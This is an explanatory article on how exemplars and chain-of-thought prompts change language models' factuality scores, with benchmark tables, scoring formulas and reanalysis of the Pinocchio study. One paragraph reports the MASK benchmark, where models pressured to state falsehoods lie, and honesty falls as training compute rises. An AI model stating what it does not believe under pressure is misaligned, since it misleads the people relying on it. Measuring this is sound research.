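# How few-shot examples and chain-of-thought prompting change the factuality scores of instruction-tuned language models

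## What a factuality score measures and what the prompt can vary

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, store a great deal of information about the world, and many people use such models to look up facts. The models also produce false statements, which read as fluently as true ones. Researchers therefore test each model on factual questions and report a factuality score, most often the percentage it answers correctly.

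The score depends partly on how researchers ask the questions. They can ask a question alone or put a few solved questions before it (few-shot prompting). They can also ask for the answer at once or have the model write intermediate steps first (chain-of-thought prompting). Intermediate steps are obviously useful in arithmetic, where one result feeds the next, but not so obviously for a question about where somebody was born. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) call the idea that reasoning should help with such questions "highly counterintuitive", but find that it does.

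### Factuality, faithfulness and honesty

Factuality is agreement between what a model states and how the world is. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines it as correctness against established sources of verification, so the correct answer has to come from outside the model. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 may name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer matches its training data but has been wrong since the Paris Games of 2024.

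Faithfulness is agreement with a text that the user supplies, such as a report to summarise. Bang and colleagues describe a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If a model is asked where the Games took place according to the document and answers "Paris", its answer is factual but unfaithful. *FaithBench* (2024), a test of summaries, has a similar example. If the passage says that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odourless is true but still counts as an error. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that some researchers treat the supplied text itself as the "fact", which makes the two terms indistinguishable. The survey follows those who reserve "factuality" for knowledge of the world.

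The distinction matters because a model can score well on one measure and badly on the other. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models on both. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% when it had to keep to a supplied document and 30.7% on closed-book questions, which a model must answer without documents or search. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% with a supplied document and 57.1% on closed-book questions. A prompt that improves the use of documents may therefore not improve closed-book answers.

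Factuality is different from honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures both by pressuring a model to say something false, then asking it about the same matter several times without pressure. If the answers given without pressure agree, the benchmark treats them as what the model "believes". Accuracy compares this belief with the truth, while honesty compares the statement made under pressure with the belief. A model that repeats a misconception it also gives under neutral questioning is inaccurate but has not lied. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) and honesty fell (−0.60), so a better factuality score is poor evidence of a more honest model.

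### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

A base model is a language model trained only to continue text, so it may follow a question with another question instead of an answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know About Facts?*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that a base model called OPT often repeated the question or wrote nothing when the prompt contained only the question. This happened less often when the prompt also included exemplars, which are solved questions and answers placed before the question being tested, because the model could then answer by continuing the pattern.

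An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to answer requests, using example answers, human feedback or both. Alpaca and Vicuna, two early open models, both started from Meta's base model LLaMA. Alpaca was trained on 52,000 demonstrations of instruction-following, and Vicuna on conversations that users had shared. Training from human feedback rewards the kinds of answer that people prefer. An instruction-tuned model therefore has a style of answering, and a readiness or reluctance to answer at all, before the prompt supplies any exemplars.

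A reasoning model is an instruction-tuned model trained further to write a reasoning text, often a long one, before its answer. In some reasoning models, called hybrids, a control token or system instruction turns this text on or off, and the setting with it on is called thinking mode. Gekhman and colleagues used three hybrids, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, because switching the mode doesn't change the parameters or any facts stored in them.

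### One question under four prompts

The question "Is Mogadishu a capital?" (it is, of Somalia) can go to a model in four ways.

| | Answer at once | Steps before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot (no exemplars) | Reply yes, no or not sure. Is Mogadishu a capital? | Reply yes, no or not sure, but work through the question step by step first. Is Mogadishu a capital? |
| Few-shot (a small number of exemplars) | Reply yes, no or not sure. Is Nairobi a capital? Yes. Is Sydney a capital? No. Is Mogadishu a capital? | Reply yes, no or not sure. Is Nairobi a capital? Nairobi is a city in Kenya and the seat of its government, so yes. Is Sydney a capital? Sydney is the largest city in Australia, but the capital is Canberra, so no. Is Mogadishu a capital? |

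None of the four prompts contains the answer, but the exemplars show that one word is enough, which words are acceptable, that "no" can be correct, and that the questions are about cities. The exemplars in the bottom right-hand cell also show what sort of steps to write, in this case locating the city and then naming the country's capital. With the zero-shot prompt with steps, the model has to choose its own.

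Hu and colleagues ran these four settings on Pinocchio, their set of 20,713 questions, with three exemplars, one for each permitted reply. The Mogadishu question was one of their reasoned exemplars. Their zero-shot instruction also included "show your evidence", so they invited some explanation even in the setting without chain-of-thought prompting. Small wording differences like this are common, so "zero-shot" scores from two studies may come from prompts with different requirements.

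Thinking mode resembles the right-hand column because in both cases text comes before the answer. Chain-of-thought prompting changes the words of the prompt, and any effect it has depends on habits the model already has. Thinking mode draws on training aimed at producing such text, and the user can turn it on without changing the question. The two can be combined in different ways, for instance by turning thinking mode off and still asking for steps in the visible answer.

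Studies sometimes pool chain-of-thought prompting with thinking mode. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses "thinking" for both. In its tests of 13 models, the Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5 families ran in thinking mode, while GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemma 3 received chain-of-thought prompts. Comparing GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 with "thinking" therefore also compares two ways of eliciting it. Even within one hybrid model, turning on thinking mode may change more than whether there is reasoning text. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a model may do better with the mode on because it saw more training examples that way.

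### What the tests look like

In the simplest format, the model gives a verdict on a claim. In Pinocchio the permitted replies are "yes", "no" and "not sure enough", and a typical question is whether Don Bradman retired from soccer. Bradman was a cricketer, and the expected reply is "not sure enough". Such questions are easy to mark, but a model can easily get them right by luck. By Hu and colleagues' label counts, a program that answered "no" every time would score about 41%.

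A multiple-choice item shows the model the correct answer among other options. Calderon and colleagues mention the question of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A multiple-choice version would list Oasis, the correct answer, with three other bands. Their items have four options, which they shuffle so that the correct answer appears in each position equally often. Guessing gets 25% of items right on average. The format tests whether a model can recognise a fact, which is easier than producing it.

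Short closed-book answers remove the list. Most work on prompting and factuality uses this format, and a handful of question sets recur:

- TriviaQA holds about 95,000 question-answer pairs from trivia and quiz-league websites, such as who wrote the novel *The Eagle Has Landed* (Jack Higgins). Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, built it as a reading test, with about six documents per question. Later researchers dropped the documents and used the questions as a test of memory.
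- EntityQuestions turns entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, into questions through fixed templates for 24 relations. "Where was Arve Furset born?" is one. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, made it to test programs that search for documents.
- PopQA applies the same method to 16 relations, including a film's director and a person's occupation, and records how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced its 14,000 or so questions to compare obscure subjects with popular ones.
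- SimpleQA contains 4,326 questions with a single indisputable answer, for example who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, describe how its writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong.
- SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned selection of 1,000 of those questions by Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*. One item asks for the longitude of Lilongwe and accepts anything between 33.7586 and 33.8022.

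SimpleQA's questions were selected to be hard for existing models. A score of 40% on it is therefore a poor guide to how often the same model errs on everyday questions, but it leaves room to see whether a prompt helps.

Long answers need a different procedure, because one response can contain dozens of facts. A grader (the rule or model that marks answers) may split the response into single claims and check each one. The sentence "Ada Lovelace was born in London in 1815" becomes a claim about a place and a claim about a year, and either can be wrong on its own. In Cheng and colleagues' test on images, people instead list the essential facts for each question first, and the grader then checks whether the response covers them and whether it contradicts anything. One response about a Mexican locomotive identified the engine but gave the wrong year of introduction, so it covered one of two essential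 facts and failed. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compares the two formats by asking five short questions separately and then together in one long query, to see whether the answers stay the same.

### From answers to a number

Suppose a test has $N$ questions, of which a model answers $C$ correctly and $W$ wrongly and leaves $U$ unattempted, so that $N = C + W + U$. An unattempted question is an abstention, a reply such as "I don't know". Two percentages follow:

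$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C}{N}, \qquad \text{accuracy among attempted answers} = \frac{C}{C+W}.$$

SimpleQA combines them in an F-score, their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2C}{2N - U}.$$

The F-score equals plain accuracy when a model never abstains, but when there are many abstentions, quite different behaviour can produce the same score. Haas and colleagues report F-scores of 28.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 28.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Gemini attempted 96.9% of the questions and got 28.7% of its attempts right, while Claude attempted 35.5% and got 54.1% of them right.

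The formula also rewards some guessing. Attempting one more question, with probability $q$ of being right, adds $2q$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever $q$ exceeds $F/2$. A model at $F = 0.4$ gains from any guess with better than a one-in-five chance of being right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can favour guessing and suggest an alternative: one point for a correct answer, nothing for an abstention and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. The difficulty is that somebody has to choose the penalty. With a penalty of nine points, for example, a model scores above zero only if it is right on more than 90% of its attempts.

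All of these numbers presuppose a decision about what counts as correct. The older rule is exact match, which *SQuAD* (2016), a reading test, defined as the percentage of predictions identical to one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and articles. *SAGE-QA* (2026) writes out a version of it that is equivalent to

$$\text{EM} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{g \in G_i} \mathbf{1}\{n(\hat{y}_i) = n(g)\},$$

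where $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's answer to question $i$, $G_i$ is the set of reference answers, and $n$ puts a text in lower case and strips articles, punctuation and surplus spaces. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the two strings agree and 0 otherwise. "Jack Higgins." passes, while "The author was Jack Higgins" fails. The rule for PopQA is looser and accepts a response if any part of it matches a reference answer, so both would pass. For SimpleQA the grader is itself a language model. It reads the response beside the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted, which removes most of the dependence on phrasing and introduces the grader's own mistakes.

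(The label "F1" needs care. In SQuAD and TriviaQA it measures the overlap in words between an answer and the reference. Hu and colleagues use it for an average over the three verdicts in Pinocchio. Haas and colleagues use it for the SimpleQA F-score.)

Pass@k allows several tries. It is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a question is correct. Sampling means that the model draws each next word at random according to its predicted probabilities, so repeated runs can differ. The measure became standard through *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which also supplies the usual estimator. The researcher draws $n$ answers per question, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, counts the $c_i$ correct ones for question $i$, and averages over the $N$ questions:

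$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{n-c_i-j}{n-j}\right).$$

The product is the probability that $k$ answers drawn without replacement from the $n$ are all wrong. With 2 correct answers in 10, pass@5 is 0.78. The more obvious calculation, $1 - 0.8^5$, gives 0.67 and underestimates the true value on average. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the estimator assumes the $n$ answers are independent draws for the same prompt.

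For factual questions, pass@k indicates what a model can produce in k tries rather than what a user gets in one. It is of little use when a question has few possible answers, because even a coin toss on yes/no questions reaches a pass@5 of 97%. For this reason, Gekhman and colleagues kept only the EntityQuestions relations with many possible answers.

### Four reasons a score can change

A factuality score depends on the model, the prompt setting, the sampling method and the grader. Published tables sometimes compare models without holding the other three constant. In the original PopQA results from 2022, GPT-3 scored 35% and the smaller open model GPT-Neo 20B scored 25%, but GPT-3 answered zero-shot, to save on fees, while GPT-Neo's prompt included 15 exemplars. The gap therefore combines the difference between the models with any effect of the exemplars. For each task format, Calderon and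 colleagues used the same prompt across all 13 of the newer models they tested.

When few-shot examples or reasoning steps change a single model's score, there are at least four possible explanations. One is that the model may recall more facts. Calderon and colleagues call a fact encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one it was trained on. A model can encode a fact yet fail to recall it when a question asks about it differently, and a better prompt might help it do so.

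A score may also rise because the prompt changed the format of the answer. For example, a base model that used to repeat the question now replies to it, or a chat model that used to write a full sentence now writes only the name, as exact match requires. In both cases, the model has access to no more facts than before.

The prompt can also change how often a model abstains. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 40 wrong, and abstains on 20. If exemplars in which every question is answered are added to the prompt, the model might guess on those 20 and get 5 right. Accuracy would rise from 40% to 45%, but accuracy among attempted answers would fall from 50% to 45%, and the F-score would barely change, from 44.4 to 45. A paper that reports only accuracy would show an improvement, even though the model gave 15 more false answers.

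Finally, the grader may mark the new responses differently. Haas and colleagues had the original SimpleQA grader mark the same responses ten times and examined where its marks differed. The inconsistently marked responses included correct answers with extra information, approximate numbers and hedged refusals. Chain-of-thought prompting can lengthen the visible response and add this kind of material, so it can change the mark even when the central answer stays the same.

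Some of these explanations are easy to check. Counting correct, wrong and unattempted answers separately shows whether the model attempts more or fewer questions, and regrading the stored responses with a second grader shows how much the result depends on the first. Format is harder to rule out because examples that set the format may also help recall. Separating the two effects requires examples designed for the purpose, such as correctly formatted ones with false answers.

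## Benchmarks run with and without exemplars and reasoning

The most direct way to measure the effects of exemplars and reasoning steps is to test a model on the same questions with neither, with each alone, and with both. Comparing the four scores shows what each adds and whether reasoning steps add more when the prompt also includes exemplars. Hu and colleagues did this in 2023 with the Pinocchio benchmark. The models they tested are now several generations old, but the paper gives enough detail for readers to check the results behind the averages.

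### The Pinocchio results

Pinocchio's questions come from existing fact-checking datasets. Ten students rewrote the claims as questions, and two authors judged 92.4% of the labels correct in a sample of 210. The seven tasks include ones on facts that change over time, claims that journalists had checked, and claims in languages other than English. The expected reply is "yes" for 8,527 questions, "no" for 8,578 and "not sure enough" for 3,608. In the source datasets, the last label means that the available evidence did not settle the claim, so a model gets no credit for a correct "yes" or "no" based on other information.

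Hu and colleagues tested three base models and eight instruction-tuned ones, ran each prompt three times and reported the means. The table gives accuracy in percent for eight of the eleven models. The last row gives the score for answering "no" every time.

| Model | Type | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with reasoning | Few-shot | Few-shot with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | base | – | – | 36.9 | 37.9 |
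| BLOOM-7B | base | 29.7 | 14.8 | 29.7 | 6.6 |
| LLaMA-7B | base | 31.8 | 22.3 | 36.8 | 35.3 |
| Alpaca-7B | tuned | 40.2 | 33.7 | 37.9 | 39.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | tuned | 33.2 | 34.2 | 35.5 | 48.5 |
| Flan-T5-11B | tuned | 24.6 | 29.9 | 25.9 | 38.4 |
| Text-Davinci-003 | tuned | 42.8 | 43.1 | 48.8 | 46.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | tuned | 46.9 | 46.8 | 47.2 | 47.1 |
| Always "no" | – | 41.4 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 41.4 |

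On average, tuned models beat base models by 16.0 points, exemplars added 7.3 points, and reasoning added 2.1 points in tuned models. In base models, reasoning left accuracy about the same or lowered it. The authors read the base models' responses and found a lot of related material that tended to crowd out the verdict.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) published the study at a conference the next year under a new title, *Towards Understanding Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*. They kept the main results and the three averages unchanged, and added comparisons between tuned models and their base models and an inspection of 100 reasoning texts.

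### Recalculating the averages

None of the ten base-model scores reaches 41.4%, the accuracy of always answering "no", and neither do 13 of the 32 tuned-model scores. (The dataset page of Hu and colleagues gives a total of 21,940 questions, but its rows add up to 20,713.) The conference version compares the models with a lower baseline of 28.3%, which was meant to detect shortcuts in the wording of the questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo's overall accuracy of 47.0% is 18.7 points above that baseline but only 5.6 points above always answering "no".

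The 16.0-point gap between tuned and base models depends heavily on OPT, which has no zero-shot scores because it seldom gave a verdict without exemplars. Its overall accuracy is listed as 18.8%, about half of what it scored with exemplars, so the missing scores must have counted as zeros in the average. The gap comes to 16.0 points only if the average includes these zeros and pools accuracy with F1. On accuracy alone, the gap is 17.5 points with the zeros and 11.3 if OPT's average covers only the two settings in which it has scores. With plain few-shot prompts, where every model has a score, the gap is 6.8 points.

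Counting the blanks as zeros is reasonable for describing what a user would get from a base model without exemplars. But it is misleading as an estimate of how much factual knowledge tuning adds, because a blank gives no information about the model's factual knowledge.

OPT also inflates the benefit of exemplars. The 7.3-point gain matches the average for the eight models that OpenAI did not make, again with both measures pooled. Without OPT, that average falls to 3.7 points. Among the tuned models, plain exemplars raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 points, with changes ranging from a 2.3-point loss for Alpaca-7B to a 6.0-point gain for Text-Davinci-003.

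Adding "Let's think step by step" to the zero-shot prompt raised the tuned models' average accuracy by 0.1 points. Adding reasoning to the exemplars raised it by 3.2 points, but nearly all of that gain came from Vicuna-7B (+13.0) and Flan-T5 (+12.5). The other six tuned models gained less than a tenth of a point on average. The scores of GPT-3.5-Turbo, the strongest model overall, stayed within 0.4 points of each other across all four prompts, about the size of the sampling error for a test this long.

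BLOOM's score instead fell from 29.7% with plain exemplars to 6.6% with reasoned ones. On questions drawn partly from tables, it scored 0.8%. A model that chose replies at random would get about a third of these right, and one that always replied "not sure enough" would get 6%, so most of BLOOM's responses probably contained no usable verdict. In the conference version, a tuned variant called BLOOMZ scored 27.5% with the reasoned exemplars, and its 20.9-point lead over BLOOM is treated as a benefit of tuning. But BLOOM scored higher than 27.5% with plain exemplars, so the tuning may mainly have kept the longer prompt from disrupting the model's answers.

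### Changes in knowledge and changes in verdict

Comparing the four prompts can show whether exemplars or reasoning change a model's score on a given test, and whether the two interact. They clearly interact for Vicuna-7B, where reasoning adds 1.0 point without exemplars and 13.0 points with them. The comparison cannot show why a score changed, because a model that switches from "not sure enough" to a correct "yes" may have recalled the fact or may just have become more likely to commit to an answer.

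Flan-T5's results suggest that the second explanation accounts for much of its gain. The table compares the model's accuracy on five of the tasks with the share of questions whose expected reply is "not sure enough".

| Task | Expected reply is "not sure enough" (%) | Few-shot accuracy (%) | Few-shot accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence partly in tables | 6.3 | 12.4 | 43.5 |
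| Facts that change over time | 10.8 | 15.1 | 31.6 |
| Claims checked by journalists | 17.0 | 17.7 | 31.1 |
| Several languages | 24.7 | 24.9 | 25.3 |
| Health and science | 28.3 | 29.7 | 35.6 |

With plain exemplars, Flan-T5's accuracy closely follows the share of "not sure enough" labels, as it would if the model gave that reply to nearly every question. When the exemplars include reasoning, its accuracy rises most on the tasks where that reply is most often wrong. The model may also be recalling more facts, but merely starting to answer "yes" or "no" would produce much the same pattern.

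Accuracy and F1 can disagree for a similar reason. Pinocchio's F1 averages over the three verdicts, so it penalises a model that relies on one of them, and always answering "no" scores only 19.5. Without exemplars, Alpaca-7B beats its base model LLaMA-7B on accuracy (40.2% against 31.8%) but loses on F1 (23.7 against 29.6). Alpaca seems to have answered "yes" most of the time. Its accuracy was close to the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes", at 52.9% against 57.6% on the facts that change over time and 28.1% against 27.5% on the journalists' claims.

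A change of prompt can also affect accuracy and F1 differently. Plain exemplars raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy by 5.0 points but lowered its F1 by 1.0. Reasoned exemplars left Vicuna-13B's accuracy at 47.0% but raised its F1 from 38.6 to 42.5. A paper that reported only one measure could describe either change as a gain or as no gain, depending on which it chose.

The plain and reasoned few-shot prompts also use different questions as exemplars. In the plain prompt, the exemplar for "not sure enough" is a politician's claim about the merits of a tax proposal. In the reasoned prompt, it is the Don Bradman question, which rests on a false premise. These exemplars suggest different rules for when to withhold a verdict. The plain few-shot prompt also omits the request for evidence that appears in the other three prompts. The reported effect of reasoning therefore includes any effect of these differences.

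Hu and colleagues inspected 100 reasoning texts, all written after exemplars that included reasoning. The reasoning and the answer were both correct in 38 cases and both wrong in 51. In another ten, only one of the two was correct, which shows that an answer can misrepresent the model's knowledge. For example, the reasoning in one response included the fact that the video for Ed Sheeran's "Castle on the Hill" had over 1.3 billion views, but the answer was that there was not enough information to tell whether it had passed 100 million. This response was counted as an error.

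### The number of exemplars

Hu and colleagues also tried different numbers of exemplars and some more elaborate methods on a sample of 1,400 questions (200 from each task). They do not name the model they used.

| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 exemplar | 44.0 | 43.7 |
| 2 exemplars | 43.6 | 43.7 |
| 3 exemplars | 43.3 | 43.9 |
| 6 exemplars | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| 9 exemplars | 44.0 | 44.0 |
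| 12 exemplars | 44.7 | 44.8 |
| 3 exemplars with long, complex reasoning | 40.0 | 39.7 |
| 3 exemplars and self-consistency | 45.1 | 45.0 |
| 3 exemplars and self-refinement | 46.0 | 46.2 |

The authors concluded that additional exemplars help more once their number passes a threshold. That is a lot to read into these figures. For accuracy $p$ on $N$ questions, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

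which is about 1.3 points here, while the whole range from 1 to 12 exemplars is 1.4 points. Individual tasks moved further, but in opposite directions. Between 1 and 12 exemplars, accuracy rose from 39.5% to 47.0% on facts that change over time and fell from 40.0% to 34.0% on health and science. With 200 questions per task, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so neither change is strong evidence of anything.

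In the 12-exemplar prompt printed in the conference version, two questions are paired with the wrong answers. For instance, a question about a film's ratings has an answer about an athletics coach. If the experiments used the prompt as printed, the mismatch did no visible harm, which would fit the idea that exemplars contribute something other than facts.

The complex exemplars had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by 3.3 points compared with the ordinary three. All three complex exemplars concerned American political claims, so their subject may have mattered as well as their length. Self-consistency, which takes the majority verdict from several of the model's answers, added 1.8 points to the three-exemplar score. Self-refinement, in which the model revises its answer after feedback from another model, added 2.7 points. Both methods require extra model calls, and the samples are too small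 to show which is better.

More recent work on other tasks also finds that the benefit of adding exemplars levels off early, at least on some measures. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) had models grade the difficulty of texts with up to three exemplars per difficulty level. The rank correlation with the reference grades rose from 0.603 without exemplars to 0.646 with one per level, then fell to 0.640 with two and 0.634 with three. But the share of exactly correct grades kept rising, so the number of exemplars worth using depends on the measure. In *FewMMBench* (2026), a test on images and text, increasing the exemplars from four to eight did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

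### Exemplars on other tests

Exemplars help tuned models much more on some tasks than on others. *INSTRUCTEVAL* (Chia, Hong and colleagues, 2023) compared zero-shot and few-shot prompts for six tuned models on two tests. MMLU, the closer of the two to a factuality test, has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. BIG-Bench Hard has 23 difficult tasks, such as navigation and logical deduction, with complicated instructions. Five exemplars changed MMLU scores by −2.7 to +4.9 points (average +0.9). Three exemplars raised BIG-Bench Hard scores by 4.4 to 19.0 points (average about 10).

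The authors suggest that multiple-choice questions, unlike complex instructions, are easy to understand without a demonstration. OPT-IML, the only model that did worse on MMLU with exemplars, had been optimised for zero-shot use. Dolly V2 scored 25.6% with five exemplars, about chance level, so its change of 0.2 points is uninformative.

Chia and colleagues also compared tuned models with their base models, using five exemplars for MMLU. The five models built on LLaMA scored between 0.9 points below it and 3.5 points above it. Flan-T5-11B beat its base model, T5, by 29.3 points, but T5 had scored 25.2%, again about the level of guessing. As in Pinocchio, the largest gaps occur where the base model can barely do the task in the required form. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) finds that base models can beat their tuned counterparts at recalling facts when researchers sample answers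 repeatedly.

Later studies mostly agree that tuning reduces the need for exemplars. The tuned models in *FewMMBench* gained little from them, while some base models improved by more than ten points. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested tuned models on mathematics, always with an instruction to reason. Exemplars that included reasoning at first appeared to help even the strong models. But the grading software took the last number in a response as the answer, while models without exemplars had followed the instruction to put the answer in a box. Once the software read the boxed answer instead, zero-shot prompts did as well as few-shot prompts or better for most recent models. Older or very small models, such as LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3.2-1B, still gained from exemplars after the correction. These results are for arithmetic and algebra, but a change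 in answer format can just as easily change scores on factual questions when the model's ability has stayed the same.

Fact verification is an exception. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), nine handwritten exemplars substantially raised the F1 scores of language models that judged whether claims were supported. The twelve models included OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. Unlike answering a question about somebody's birthplace, judging support requires a threshold for what counts as "supported", and exemplars can show the threshold used in a particular dataset.

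### Reasoning prompts on other tests

Hu and colleagues tried only one wording for zero-shot reasoning. *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models* (Hebenstreit, 2024) tested nine wordings, along with a direct prompt containing only the question and its options. It ran six tuned models on 198 multiple-choice questions, 33 from each of six datasets on common sense, science and medicine. The runs date from early 2023.

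The score was Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement with the correct answers after allowing for chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and random answering gives about 0. A constant "no" on Pinocchio would earn nothing on this scale, so the measure avoids one of the problems with plain accuracy.

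Averaged over the six models, the direct prompt scored 0.49 and the nine reasoning prompts scored between 0.47 and 0.54. Two of the nine, one asking for a dialogue between a professor and a student and the other asking the model to criticise its own answer, did no better than the direct prompt. GPT-4, then the newest model, gained more, rising from 0.71 with the direct prompt to between 0.74 and 0.83 with reasoning. Flan-T5 scored 0.49 with the direct prompt and at best 0.50 with reasoning, in contrast to its large gain on Pinocchio. That gain came with reasoned exemplars, and Pinocchio allows the answer "not sure enough", which these multiple-choice questions do not.

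Hebenstreit concluded that reasoning prompts significantly improve performance. That is fair for GPT-4 but less so for the average, where most of the confidence intervals overlap with the direct prompt's. Picking the best of nine prompts on the same 198 questions also tends to exaggerate the benefit. The gains also varied by dataset. "Let's think step by step" raised the score from 0.24 to 0.46 on StrategyQA, where questions require several unstated steps, but only from 0.21 to 0.22 on medical board exams.

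*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) found a similar division in a much larger comparison, which combined results from over 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Reasoning prompts helped a lot in mathematics and logic and much less elsewhere. On MMLU they made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign, which indicates symbolic calculation. In *FewMMBench*, reasoning prompts lowered the scores of every model tested, both base and tuned.

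The closest successor to Pinocchio is *CANDY* (2025), a test of Chinese fact-checking that used the same four prompts on newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. The averages over all models were:

| | Accuracy (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.1 | 58.7 |
| Zero-shot with reasoning | 70.9 | 62.1 |
| Few-shot | 69.4 | 58.8 |
| Few-shot with reasoning | 71.9 | 64.4 |

Reasoning added 2.8 points of accuracy without exemplars and 2.5 with them, while exemplars added 1.3 points without reasoning and 1.0 with it. The two effects on accuracy were nearly independent, unlike in Vicuna-7B, where they interacted strongly. On F1, exemplars without reasoning added 0.1 points, while reasoning added 3.4 points without exemplars and 5.6 with them. The models also tended to label claims as misinformation, so changes in how often they chose each label may explain part of these gains too.

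The average hides opposite effects on different models. On a separate measure of overconfidence, reasoning lowered GPT-4o's score from 7.2 to 5.3 but raised the score of Baichuan4-Turbo, a Chinese model, from 15.4 to 24.7.

Results from 2026 suggest that exemplars matter less when a model uses its own trained reasoning. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, the first exemplar per difficulty level improved the rank correlation by 0.080 when models answered directly, 0.063 when a prompt asked them to reason, and 0.016 when they used native reasoning (thinking mode). The difference was much smaller on exact accuracy, where the gain with direct answers was only about 1.3 times the gain with native reasoning.

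## Experiments on what exemplars contribute

Comparing scores with and without exemplars, as in the Pinocchio study, cannot show whether the exemplars supply related information, help the model retrieve a fact it already stores, or only demonstrate what an acceptable answer looks like. Some researchers have therefore altered the exemplars, for instance by giving them false answers, while others have trained the model on selected facts before the test.

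### Exemplars with wrong answers

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether exemplars work by supplying correct information, in which case false ones should be useless. The experiment replaced the correct label in each of 16 exemplars with a random one from the permitted set. It covered six models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. For nearly all the models, random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points compared with correct ones, and the average loss on multiple choice was 1.7 points. The loss was smallest (0.1 to 0.9 points) in MetaICL, a model with extra training in using exemplars.

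Other changes did more damage. Replacing the exemplars' texts with unrelated sentences lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels reduced scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Exemplars that no longer paired texts with labels gave little or no benefit. So the exemplars helped mainly by showing the kind of text, the permitted answers and the layout. For example, if a model already associates praise with the word "positive", the exemplars only have to show that "positive" is one of the options.

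But with two classes, half of all random labels are correct by chance. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, instead swapped the labels systematically, so that every text of one class carried the same wrong label. With 40 such exemplars, the base model GPT-J was 28 points less accurate than with correct ones. The drop was 15 points with random labels and 12 when only half the exemplars were labelled correctly. On tasks with more than two classes, GPT-J's errors increasingly followed the swap, so it was picking up the false rule from the prompt. Min and colleagues had also found that GPT-J lost almost 10 points in classification when every label was wrong.

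Halawi and colleagues also examined what models would have answered partway through their computation. A language model processes text in successive layers, and the logit lens turns an intermediate layer's output into a prediction. Accuracy with correct and false exemplars was similar in the early layers and diverged in later ones. Switching off GPT-J's layers after the sixteenth raised its accuracy with false exemplars from 37.4% to 47.7%, and lowered its accuracy with correct ones only from 65.5% to 64.0%. Three instruction-tuned models showed the same pattern. A model can therefore score lower after a change of exemplars even though its earlier layers had produced a better answer. However, the prompts in these tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, contained the information needed, and recalling a fact such as a birthplace may work differently.

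Correct pairing matters more in open-ended tasks. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested two base models on MT-Bench, which uses GPT-4 to grade responses to varied requests on a scale from 1 to 10. The table gives the scores for the first response in each conversation, with three exemplars in the prompt.

| What the prompt contains | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
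|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions with their correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |
| Answers without the questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions without the answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| The same answers, each moved to the wrong question | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Answers to other questions of the same kind | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Answers to questions of a different kind | 4.13 | 3.73 |

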